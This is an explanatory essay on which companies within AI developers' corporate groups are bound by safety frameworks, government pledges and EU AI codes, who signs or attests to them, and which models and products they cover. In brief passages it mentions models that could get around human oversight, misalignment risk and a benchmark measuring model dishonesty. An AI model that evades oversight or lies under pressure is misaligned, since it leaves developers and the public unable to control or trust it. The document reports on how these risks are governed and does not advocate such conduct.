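# How voluntary AI safety frameworks apply across corporate groups, and who attests to them

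## What is a corporate group, and what does it mean to attest to a safety framework?

An AI safety framework is a document in which the developer of an AI model sets out how it assesses severe risks from the model and keeps them within limits. A corporate group is a set of companies under common control. AI developers are usually corporate groups, in which one company owns the others, another trains the models, and others sell products or deal with customers in one region. A framework often carries only the group's brand, but laws and contracts apply to individual companies. A reader may therefore be unable to tell which company made the promises, which products they cover, or who would have to answer a request for proof.

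### Companies and control

A company has what lawyers call separate legal personality, which means it can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and is responsible for its own debts. This comes with limited liability, so shareholders can lose the money they put into a company, but its creditors cannot pursue them for the rest of what it owes. The classic English case concerned Aron Salomon, a boot maker who turned his business into a company in 1892 and took 20,001 of its 20,007 shares. After the company became insolvent, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held unanimously that the creditors could not sue the shareholders for its debts, because the company was legally separate from Salomon even though he owned almost all of it.

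The same rule holds when the shareholder is itself a company, which is how groups form. Under American securities rules, as worded on FindLaw's *Definitions of terms used in the rules and regulations* page, a parent is a person that controls one or more others, and a subsidiary is a person under another's control ("person" here includes companies). The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines an affiliate as a person that controls another, is under its control, or shares a controller with it. Two subsidiaries of one parent are therefore affiliates, even if neither owns a share in the other. Control means the power to direct management and policies, through voting shares, by contract or in some other way. It usually comes from owning most of the shares.

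A company can also control another through a subsidiary. In an example from US merger rules, published by the FTC (the US competition agency), corporation A owns all of B, and B owns 75 percent of C. A controls C even though it holds no shares in C itself, and A is the "ultimate parent entity" because nobody controls it. If two companies each own half the voting shares of a third, both are its ultimate parents, so a joint venture can belong to two groups at once.

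A parent company can usually make a subsidiary follow a policy, if only by replacing the directors who refuse. But when the parent makes a promise to an outsider, the subsidiary isn't bound by it unless it has made the promise too or some law imposes the duty on it. Courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and the people or companies that control it, generally where those in control have done wrong. These cases are exceptions, and in English law the exceptions are narrow.

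### Why "Google" is not a legal entity

Almost everyone would call Google a company, for example, but the name can refer to things that cannot sign a contract. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report that the group's listed parent files with the US securities regulator, uses "Google" for a trademark, for the largest of the group's businesses, and for two segments in the accounts.

Various companies have "Google" in their names. The best known is Google LLC. Its lawyers stated in a filing at the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) that it is a subsidiary of XXVI Holdings Inc., itself a subsidiary of Alphabet Inc. Alphabet's *Subsidiaries of the Registrant* (2026) lists only three subsidiaries, which are those two and Alphabet Capital US LLC, but companies may leave minor subsidiaries off such lists, so it doesn't show how large the group is.

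Customers mostly deal with companies further down the corporate group. Google publishes a table showing which company "Google" refers to in its business contracts, depending on the customer's billing address. For paid use of the Gemini API, which gives software developers access to Google's AI models, the table lists fourteen companies. A customer in Chicago contracts with Google LLC, one in Paris with Google Cloud France, and one in Berlin with Google Cloud EMEA Limited, a Dublin company. A consumer in Berlin who uses Google's ordinary services contracts with a different Dublin company, Google Ireland Limited.

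In those consumer terms, Google (2026) defines "Google" as Google Ireland Limited "and its affiliates", and defines an affiliate as a member of the Google group, meaning Google LLC and its subsidiaries. Alphabet Inc. sits above Google LLC, so it falls outside this definition, although it would be an affiliate under the securities definition. Which companies "and its affiliates" covers therefore depends on the definition being used.

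Alphabet has centralised some of its AI research, including development of the frontier models (the most capable ones) that its businesses use, and it reports this work at Alphabet level, outside the two Google segments. This accounting choice does not establish which company employs the researchers or owns the models. Still, someone who sees "Google" under a safety promise could reasonably take it to mean Alphabet Inc., Google LLC or a company in Dublin.

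### An example group

Real groups are too tangled to test rules on, so an invented one is useful. It has four companies:

- **Parent** controls the other three and has revenue of $3 billion.
- **Lab** trains the AI model and earns $40 million.
- **App** sells a chatbot built on Lab's model.
- **Europe** is the company with which customers in the European Union sign their contracts.

The revenue figures matter wherever a rule applies only to large developers. Lab is small by its own revenue but part of a large business when its affiliates are included. California's SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue toward its $500 million threshold.

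Control also runs in one direction. Parent can instruct Lab, App and Europe, but Lab cannot instruct any of the others. Parent can therefore use its ownership to make the whole group keep a promise that Parent makes. If Lab promises that nobody will use its model in a certain way, it can enforce that internally, but it needs a contract to hold any other company to it. For example, Lab could license the model to App on the condition that App complies.

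The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, classifies companies by what they do, not by who owns them. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The definition of provider mentions trademarks, but the duties fall on the person or body using the trademark.

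### Frameworks, pledges and codes

Companies make safety commitments in several kinds of document, and the differences between them affect what a group's name on the page is worth.

Companies write their own safety frameworks and, where no law requires one, can also change them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes these frameworks as a new type of risk management document, typically about catastrophic risks such as chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI. It counts 12 companies with a published framework in May 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

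A company that publishes a safety framework may be keeping a promise to governments as well as describing its own policy. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose text is available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The organisations undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The pledge is voluntary, and its text sets no penalty for breaking it. It allows the organisations to change their approach later if they explain the change in public.

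A voluntary code can also have legal effects. The main example is the EU's code for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that a provider that signs and follows the code can use it to show compliance with duties under the AI Act. Providers that don't sign have the same duties and must show compliance in some other way. It therefore matters a good deal which company in a group has signed.

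### Adopting, signing, attesting and auditing

"Committing to" a safety framework can mean at least four different acts by a company, though people often speak of it as one.

Adopting a framework means deciding to make it company policy. The decision is internal, and outsiders learn of it through publication. Parent's board could adopt a framework for the whole group before anyone at Lab had changed any procedures.

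A company that signs a code accepts commitments that someone else has written. The person who signs must have the power to act for the company. For the EU code, the European Commission's *General FAQ* asks for a signature from someone with enough authority to bind the provider, such as a senior executive. An executive with full authority to bind App may have no authority to bind Lab. A signature commits the company to future conduct but is not evidence that the company has followed through.

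To attest to something is to state it as fact. The term comes from product standards. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, places attestation after two other steps. Someone first gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit, and someone then reviews it and decides whether it demonstrates that the product or organisation meets the requirements. The attestation is the statement that follows from that decision. It is called a supplier's declaration if the product's maker issues it, and a certification if a body independent of both maker and user does. A formal statement that a company has adopted a safety framework is also an attestation, but it is much easier to show that a company has adopted a framework than that it follows it.

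Carnahan and Phelps note that industries generally rely on a supplier's own declaration when a failure would do little harm, when there are suitable penalties for selling products that fail the requirements, or when there is a way to get such products off the market. Safety frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, so the first reason does not apply. Relying on a developer's own declaration would have to be justified by penalties or by the power to withdraw a model. The assurance in an attestation is also not by itself a contractual or other legal guarantee, according to the *Attestation* entry in the glossary of Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure project. A customer of Europe who reads that Lab "attests" to something should therefore not assume that this gives them a right against Lab.

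In the standards vocabulary, an audit is a systematic, independent and documented process of collecting records and other information and judging them against requirements. It comes before the attestation and supplies evidence for it. The auditor may then certify the result, or the company may rely on the auditor's report when it makes its own declaration. A company can also attest without an outside audit, and not every audit leads to an attestation.

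The argument for outside review is that the people who run a framework know far more about it than anyone else. Homewood and colleagues point out that this gap also exists inside companies, between those who carry out the framework and the senior managers, directors and other employees who cannot see the work. The gap is presumably wider in a group, since Parent's directors may work in a different company from the people who test the model. Homewood and colleagues also distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company does what its framework requires, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to contain the risks. Lab could pass the first and fail the second. They use "review" for checks against a company's own voluntary standards and "audit" for more formal processes, often against legal duties, but usage varies.

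In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "audit" more broadly, to mean that a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. They are sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They want auditors to look at the whole organisation, including its security, decision-making and internal use of AI, because harm can arise from a model that never reaches a customer.

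This is persuasive, but it is unclear what "the whole organisation" covers in a corporate group. Brundage and colleagues propose audits for companies that train frontier models or significantly extend them, not for companies that only deploy or integrate other companies' models. On that approach, the audit covers Lab if its model is a frontier model. It does not cover App unless App extends the model enough to count as a developer, for example by adding the ability to use software tools. Parent trains nothing, but it may well decide whether to release the model.

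### Who is bound, what is covered, who vouches

Suppose the example group does all four things. Parent's board adopts a framework under the group's brand. An executive of App signs a code. The head of research at Lab attests that Lab ran every test the framework requires, and an outside auditor visits Lab and agrees. Each of these acts may be genuine, but a hospital in Lyon that buys the chatbot has its contract with Europe, which has not adopted a framework, signed a code or attested to anything.

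The hospital's position depends on three questions: who the framework binds, what it covers and who vouches for it. The brand on the framework could stand for Parent alone or for all four companies, and App's signature may or may not commit anyone besides App. The tests concerned Lab's model, but the hospital uses App's chatbot, which may have different instructions, tools and safeguards. Lab may also be running a stronger model internally that no customer has seen. Lab's head of research knows what happened in the tests but has no authority over App or Europe. Parent's chief executive has authority over all four companies but may know about the tests only from a summary.

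These questions need separate answers. A framework could bind all four companies but cover only one model, or it could cover every product in the group while no named person will state that anyone follows it.

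## Which company in the group do AI developers' frameworks and pledges name?

Five large American developers issued new or revised safety frameworks between April and July 2026, but only OpenAI and xAI identify legal entities in theirs. Meta, Google and Anthropic each use a brand name without specifying which company it stands for. The five frameworks are Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of 7 April, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) of 17 April, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of 28 May, a framework from xAI (2026) that took effect on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

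| Framework | Company named | Other group companies | Models and products covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI OpCo LLC for California's law, OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU code | The OpenAI Foundation, through a board committee; no general rule on affiliates | Models that meet the Californian or EU legal definitions; no product by name |
| xAI | xAI LLC | None | "Frontier AI models, such as Grok"; X appears only as a source of public comments |
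| Google | "Google", undefined | None | Models near or above the capabilities of other Google models; no product by name |
| Meta | "Meta", undefined | None in the scope and governance sections | Models above a capability or computing threshold; Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp appear as places where Meta uses AI |
| Anthropic | "Anthropic", undefined | None in the scope and governance sections | All publicly deployed models, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks |

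Making a promise under a brand name can benefit the public because it encourages people to hold the whole group to it, but it also lets each company in the group deny that the promise was its own. A named company can't easily deny the promise, but naming only one company may excuse the others from it.

### OpenAI divides the duties between two companies

OpenAI wrote its framework to show how it meets particular laws. The framework is both the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary of the fuller safety and security framework that OpenAI keeps under the EU code.

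OpenAI divides responsibility in the same way. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law for covered models in the United States. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU code, and OpenAI identifies it as the provider in the EU of the group's general-purpose models with systemic risk (the AI Act's category for the most capable models). The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. Both companies maintain internal governance meant to ensure that the framework's processes are carried out.

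This is the clearest allocation in the five frameworks. If the hospital in Lyon used an OpenAI model, it could learn from the framework which company has to comply with the EU code, but not how much that company can do.

In the example group, Europe corresponds to the Irish company. Europe's directors can ask for test results and object to a release, but they can't order Lab to retrain a model. They could refuse to put the model on the EU market, but Parent could then replace them. Europe would be in a much better position if a contract entitled it to Lab's test results and allowed it to withdraw the model. OpenAI doesn't mention such a contract in its framework or say which of its companies trains the models.

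Under OpenAI's framework, material updates go "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited. The framework includes no matching role for a board or manager of OpenAI OpCo LLC. OpenAI's legal department oversees the update process and determines which updates are necessary. The framework does not require either body to approve a change or see it before it takes effect. It also omits how the Foundation, OpCo and the Irish company are related, including which of them controls the others.

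The allocation also gives no company specific responsibility for countries such as the UK and Japan. They are covered only by the general statement that OpCo and the Irish company see to the framework's processes. This omission is understandable in a document about Californian and European law, but OpenAI sells its models in many other places.

It is harder to tell which company makes the voluntary promises. When it published the new framework, OpenAI (2026) described its older *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond current law. The two documents overlap, but the older one may define catastrophic risk differently, and it doesn't depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. OpenAI has assigned its duties under SB 53 and the EU code to named companies, but the new framework doesn't do the same for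 promises that exceed those duties. The identity of the promisor matters most for these promises, because no statute identifies the company responsible for keeping them.

### xAI names itself and leaves out its owner

xAI's framework begins with "xAI LLC", followed by "xAI" in brackets as a defined term. Every later "xAI" therefore means that one company. The previous version, which xAI (2025) last updated on 30 December 2025, used the short name throughout and never identified a legal entity, although xAI stated in it that the framework complied with SB 53.

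The newer wording identifies xAI LLC, which has changed both owner and name, as the only company making the promise. xAI LLC undertakes to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Its parent could press for an earlier release without breaking any promise of its own. The parent could also press for a new framework, since xAI reserves the right to change its approach.

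The effect on products is less obvious. xAI's Grok models are available on the social network X, and in 2025 xAI presented this as a safety measure because it could watch how the public used Grok there and respond quickly to signs of danger. The 2026 version of the framework mentions X only as a place where xAI monitors public comments. xAI does not state which company runs X or whether that company has agreed to follow the framework. If a separate affiliate runs X, nothing in the framework suggests that the affiliate has agreed to follow it.

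xAI became more exact about who was promising and less exact about what. The 2025 framework contained two numerical conditions for deployment. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal test about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. Neither number appears in the 2026 framework, which relies on tiers of risk, safety margins and an overall judgement. An outsider can hold a company to a number more easily than to its own view of what is acceptable, so some of what the public gained from "LLC" it lost elsewhere in the document.

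### Does Google's framework reach the rest of Alphabet?

Google's framework refers to "Google" throughout without defining it, and never mentions Alphabet. The page that hosts the document, Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, calls it "our" framework and pairs it with "Google's AI Principles". The party making the commitments could therefore be Google LLC, Google DeepMind or the whole Alphabet group. Google's consumer terms identify the company more precisely.

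Most of the wording suggests a scope narrower than Alphabet. Google compares its frontier models with "other Google models". One of its danger thresholds is the point where AI could fully automate the work of any team of researchers "at Google" trying to improve AI. It defines internal deployment as a release restricted to "Google employees" and external deployment as a release to entities outside Google. None of this commits companies that Alphabet owns separately from Google, such as the driverless-car company Waymo.

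Whether Waymo counts as part of Google affects which safeguards the framework requires. Suppose Google gave Waymo's engineers access to an unreleased model that had reached one of the framework's thresholds for misuse. If Waymo is outside Google, this is an external deployment. Google would have to put safeguards on the model's use, such as monitoring and training it to refuse dangerous requests, and judge the remaining risk acceptable before the release. If Waymo is part of Google, the deployment is internal, and the framework does not require those safeguards.

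Google justifies the lighter treatment on the grounds that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by insiders. That argument is fair for people who have been through Google's checks, but weaker for staff of an affiliate with its own hiring and computer systems. The narrower reading of "Google" is therefore safer here, and it also fits the text better. Even under that reading, Google can skip its full capability assessment for small, private external releases if the appropriate internal body accepts the risk, and Waymo itself has no obligations under the framework once it has the model.

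Alphabet's directors have some part in overseeing Google's AI. In an update on its AI responsibility work, Google (2026) describes a launch review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking.) The board members' presence gives Alphabet a way to influence these decisions, but doesn't make it a party to the framework. Google leaves decisions under the framework to "the appropriate governance function" and the review of updates to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", without naming either, so an outsider can't tell whether the council is one of them.

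### Meta and Anthropic write as single companies

Meta's framework doesn't define "Meta" either, but it reads more like a policy for a whole group. The Chief AI Officer oversees model evaluations and measures to reduce risk. A Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the work, an internal governance team checks on the product teams, and Meta's board oversees compliance. New launches "across the company" go through a mandatory risk review. Meta added the Chief AI Officer and the Director to the framework in the April 2026 version.

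These arrangements make it reasonable to assume that Meta's framework extends to the product businesses, but this is still an assumption. The framework lists Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp in a passage about Meta's history of using AI, outside the section on scope, and lists them as products rather than companies. The director of a Meta subsidiary could read the framework and still not know whether the subsidiary had adopted it or had only received instructions from people who had.

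In its policy, Anthropic separates its plans "as a company", which it expects to achieve whatever its competitors do, from recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to commit to alone. Readers can tell from this distinction which promises depend on other developers, but not which Anthropic company is making the rest.

Anthropic (2026) comes closest to identifying the company on a separate page about its commitments, where it describes itself as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose charter also includes a public purpose) with headquarters in San Francisco. The group has at least one other company. ConductAtlas' *EEA data controller is Anthropic Ireland Limited*, an entry in a service that tracks companies' terms, records that Anthropic's privacy policy names the Irish company as data controller for the European Economic Area. The data controller decides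 why and how an organisation uses personal data, and European privacy law requires companies to identify it. No similar rule applies to the voluntary safety policy, and its scope and governance sections do not mention the Irish company.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has separate documents for its own standards and for the law. It published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025 for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while its *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary. Separating them is a sensible way to stop legal definitions from narrowing the broader policy. But a reader checking who is responsible may find the answer in the legal document and have to guess whether it also applies to the voluntary one.

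Anthropic also uses contracts to reach companies it doesn't own. A designated executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. Suppliers must follow a vendor code and apply equivalent standards in their own supply chains, though the code covers matters such as labour rights, privacy and legal compliance more than catastrophic risk. A group could use similar contracts between its own companies, such as a licence from Lab that holds App to the framework. App's obligations would then be spelled out exactly, which they aren't if the two companies only share a brand.

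### The models and products covered

All five frameworks are mainly about models. They differ in how they decide which models are dangerous enough to include.

OpenAI uses the definitions in Californian and EU law. Meta includes a new or substantially modified general-purpose model if it took at least 10^26 computing operations to train, or if it is likely to be more capable than existing models in an area where Meta sees a risk of catastrophe. A model can also qualify if it matches an earlier one that Meta had judged dangerous without safeguards. Google compares a model with its other models. xAI gives Grok as an example of a frontier model but does not define the term. An outsider can check whether a model meets a legal definition, but such a definition will miss a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Meta's combination of a compute threshold and a judgement about capabilities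 seems better, even if only Meta can make that judgement.

A framework can cover a product indirectly, when the product changes what the model can do. OpenAI will update its report on a model subject to the EU AI Act if the model's use or integration into "OpenAI's systems" has materially undermined the case that the model's risks are acceptable. xAI may run new evaluations if integrating a model into "xAI's systems" materially increases risk. Meta will publish a new preparedness report, which describes a model's risks and safeguards, when new tools or workflows make a released model materially more capable in a dangerous area.

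In the example group, App might connect its chatbot to a tool that can run computer code, which Lab never included in its tests. If the framework belongs to the whole group, App's product is one of the group's own systems, and the change should prompt a new look at the risks. If it belongs to Lab alone, the product may be treated as just another customer's software. xAI's definition clearly raises this problem, because "xAI's systems" literally means the systems of xAI LLC. The company collects feedback from outside businesses that build on its models, so it might learn of such a change anyway, but that alone would not give it a duty to assess the change.

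The frameworks also treat internal use differently from public release. OpenAI applies its processes to models deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal models that might get around human oversight. Anthropic's risk reports cover every publicly deployed model. They also cover internal models whose risks from misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. At a minimum, that includes any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Meta defines internal deployment as access for "Meta personnel" only, and has a separate category for releases to a limited set of vetted outsiders.

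An affiliate may fit none of these categories neatly. If Lab gives App's engineers an unreleased model, the public can't use it, but people outside the company that built it can. The same difficulty arises with outside partners. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners access to its Mythos Preview model for defensive security work, then extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The scope section of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* refers only to public and internal deployment, and it's hard to say which of the two this was. Meta's category for vetted outsiders would cover such partners, but it would cover a sister company only if Meta regarded that company as external.

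A group could fix this with a sentence stating whether affiliates' staff count as insiders. The frameworks give no rule for deciding this, but I would count them as insiders only if they work under the same access controls and monitoring as the developer's staff, because common ownership alone does not prevent misuse.

### The names on the government pledges

Government pledges have mostly used the names the public knows. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All seven were among the 16 organisations that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. The other nine were Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

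The Seoul list names companies in different ways, and nobody seems to have asked the signatories to identify themselves consistently. "Samsung Electronics" is one company in a larger group that shares the Samsung name. "Google" is as ambiguous here as elsewhere, and its publicly traded parent, Alphabet, is not on the list. "Meta" and "Microsoft" could each mean the parent alone or everything it controls. "Zhipu.ai" looks like a web address.

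The text, as archived by AGORA, calls them all "organisations" without defining the word, but it defines an organisation's "home government" as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. This definition suggests that the drafters had whole groups in mind, each with one headquarters, so "Google" is unlikely to have meant only a regional subsidiary such as the one in Dublin. The definition doesn't show whether Alphabet or Google LLC made the promise, because both have their headquarters in California.

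The commitments apply to the organisations' frontier "models or systems", so in one respect they are broader than a framework that deals only with models. App's chatbot could qualify as a system if it is general-purpose and as capable as the most advanced ones. But the organisations made promises only about "their" models and systems. If Parent signed for the group, the chatbot is covered, but if Lab signed for itself, App can argue that the chatbot belongs to App, which made no commitments.

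The archived text also lists no individual signatories, whereas the EU code must be signed by someone who can bind the provider. Without a signatory's name and position, an outsider cannot check whether the person who agreed could speak for the parent, the laboratory or both.

Later documents do little to clarify which company in each group made the Seoul commitments. OpenAI's 2026 framework names the companies responsible under two laws but does not connect them to those commitments, and xAI's framework doesn't mention Seoul. Anthropic's page on voluntary commitments goes further in one way, by describing what Anthropic believes it has done under each pledge. The page covers the Seoul commitments, a code of conduct from the G7 group of wealthy democracies, the Seoul AI Business Pledge and the Trusted Tech Alliance. It also describes testing by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center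 for AI Standards and Innovation. However, the only name on all of the pledges is still "Anthropic".

The Seoul commitments require organisations to assign roles and responsibilities for keeping their promises, and to be open about how they keep those promises. A signatory could partly meet both requirements by publishing the name of the responsible company, as OpenAI has done for California and the EU. But the commitments don't require this, and a group can comply by assigning the work to a team without disclosing which company employs it.

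## Who signs the European Union's AI codes, the parent or each affiliate?

Under both EU AI codes, the company that should sign is the one whose legal duty the code helps meet. In a corporate group, this could be the laboratory, a product business or a regional subsidiary. It is the parent only if the parent itself provides or uses the AI. The European Commission's published answers about signing include no rule on whether a parent's signature also covers its affiliates. Seven advertising agencies with the McCann name signed one of the codes separately, while Google and Microsoft appear on the public lists only under their brand names.

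### What a signature brings

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The chapter on safety and security is for the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose systemic risk. The drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025).

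Signing the code gives a provider an easier way to show compliance and also affects how the Commission treats it. The European Commission (2025) states in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, and that it may count the commitments they have carried out in their favour when it sets a fine. It expects a company that does not sign to explain how its own measures meet the law, for example by comparing them with those in the code, and may send that company more requests for information and for access to its models.

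These advantages are limited because the Commission could still find a signatory that follows the code in breach of the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. Its preamble describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and giving no presumption of conformity. Such a presumption would require regulators to treat a company that followed the code as complying with the law unless someone showed otherwise, an effect that official technical standards can have.

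The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) followed in June 2026. It addresses how people can tell that AI made something, a smaller problem than catastrophic risk. But it has far more signatories, of many more kinds, so it is better evidence of how groups sign. The code divides its commitments by role. Section 1 covers providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text, which must mark their output so that software can detect it. For most content, they promise at least two layers of marking: digitally signed metadata and a watermark that people can't perceive. Section 2 covers deployers, which must disclose deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

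The duties behind the transparency code have applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Signing the code brings much the same benefits as signing the general-purpose code. The limit is also similar, because following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### How a company signs

| | General-purpose AI code | Transparency code |
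|---|---|---|
| Who may sign | Any current or potential future provider of a general-purpose model | Providers and deployers with marking or disclosure duties; model providers and makers of marking or detection tools may also sign Section 1 |
| Who signs the form | A person with enough authority to bind the provider, such as a senior executive | A senior executive with enough authority to bind the provider or deployer |
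| Parts a company can sign separately | Chapters | Sections, but not individual commitments |
| How to withdraw | At any time | By a letter from an executive at the same level as the one who signed |

To sign the code, a company checks whether it is eligible, has an executive sign a form, and emails the form to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) described a signature as a signal that the provider intends to follow the code.

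Both codes require a signer who can bind "the provider" (or, for the transparency code, the deployer), which is the closest either comes to a rule about groups. This requirement suggests that each signature binds one identifiable company. Parent's chief executive can't sign for Lab just because Parent owns it, since company law and Lab's internal rules determine who can sign on Lab's behalf. Lab's board could, however, authorise Parent's chief executive to sign.

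It seems reasonable to infer that a parent can sign for several companies if it names them and has authority from each, but neither the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the general-purpose code nor its *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* deals with affiliates. A group that wants its affiliates covered would be unwise to assume that the parent's signature includes them.

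If a provider with no systemic-risk models chooses to sign the safety chapter, the European Commission already expects it to specify which of its models the chapter will apply to. Adding a line to the form for the companies that the signature covers would settle the question about affiliates with little extra work. The AI Office will review the general-purpose code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any updated version. An update would be a natural time to add the line.

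Companies can sign parts of the codes, but they then get fewer of the benefits. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter of the general-purpose code. The European Commission notes that xAI will have to show in other ways that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. Under the transparency code, a company can sign one section without the other, but it has to accept every commitment in a section it signs.

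A group could have difficulty withdrawing from the transparency code if Parent's chief executive signed for App, because it is unclear whether App's own chief executive is "at the same level" and could write the withdrawal letter. This problem doesn't arise if App signs for itself.

### Which company is the provider?

To decide who should sign the general-purpose code, a group has to work out which of its companies is the provider. That depends largely on which one places the model on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, even for free.

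In the guidelines' examples, company A is the provider if it places a model on the market, whether A developed the model itself or company B developed it on A's behalf. These examples don't depend on who owns whom, so they should apply to sister companies as well as to unrelated ones. The provider in a group could therefore be a company that has never trained a model.

Within a corporate group, it is harder to tell when one company develops a model "on behalf of" another. An outside contractor works for the customer that placed the order, but a group's laboratory may train one model for all the group's businesses without an order from any of them. OpenAI names its Irish company as the EU provider of its systemic-risk models. That fits the guidelines if whichever OpenAI company trains the models does so on the Irish company's behalf, and a contract between the two would be the obvious evidence.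 The trademark part of the definition helps little when the whole group trades under one brand.

The guidelines also cover a model that one company trains and another builds into a product. Suppose Lab supplies its model to App, which uses it in a chatbot. If Lab first makes the model available to App on the EU market, Lab is the model's provider. App may be the provider of the chatbot, which the Act treats as a separate AI system. If Lab supplies the model outside the EU and App then sells the chatbot in the EU, Lab is normally still the model's provider, because the model has reached the EU market inside the chatbot.

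Lab can avoid this result only by ruling out distribution and use of the model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If App sells the chatbot there anyway, App becomes the provider of the model too.

An exclusion like this costs an independent supplier its European sales, but inside a group it may cost nothing. Parent could have Lab exclude the EU in its licence to App, then let App sell there anyway. That would move the provider's duties to App, which can't retrain the model. It would be hard to call the exclusion unequivocal if Lab knew about App's European sales, but the guidelines don't address this. Clifford Chance thinks the rule calls for careful case-by-case assessment and explicit terms in the relevant documents. For a group, this means licences between its companies that match what those companies actually do.

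App could also become a provider by changing the model. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If Lab's model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, App would have to use more than 2 × 10^25 to modify it. The Commission expects few modifications to reach that level at present, so ordinary fine-tuning for a chatbot would leave Lab as the provider.

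The test applies only to a company that is distinct from the original provider and isn't acting on its behalf. App is a distinct company, but if it fine-tunes the model on Lab's instructions, it may be acting for Lab. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the model's weights, the numerical values learned in training. If the weights never leave Lab's computers, that suggests Lab is the provider.

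A group can also place a model on the market without releasing it. The guidelines treat a model used only internally as placed on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. For example, if Europe relied on an unreleased Lab model to run its customer service, the model could be on the EU market before any customer had used it directly.

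### Providers outside the EU

The AI Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever the providers are based. The July 2026 amendments did not change this, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market there. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this requirement if the model poses no systemic risk and meets the Act's conditions on licensing and openness.

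Under Article 54 of the Act, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties. It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, answers requests from the AI Office and cooperates with the authorities. If it believes the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

A group can appoint its own European subsidiary as representative, but that doesn't make the subsidiary the provider. If Lab is the provider and Europe is its representative, Lab still has to assess and reduce the model's risks. If Europe is the provider, it has those duties itself and doesn't need a representative, because it is already in the EU. Being the representative also wouldn't obviously give Europe's managers the power to sign the code for Lab, since Article 54 covers documents and contact with regulators.

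A subsidiary seems unlikely to report its own group, even if required to, because a director who ended the arrangement would cut off the group's European business. An outside firm would find it easier to report the group, although Lab would be paying that firm too.

### One regulator for the whole group

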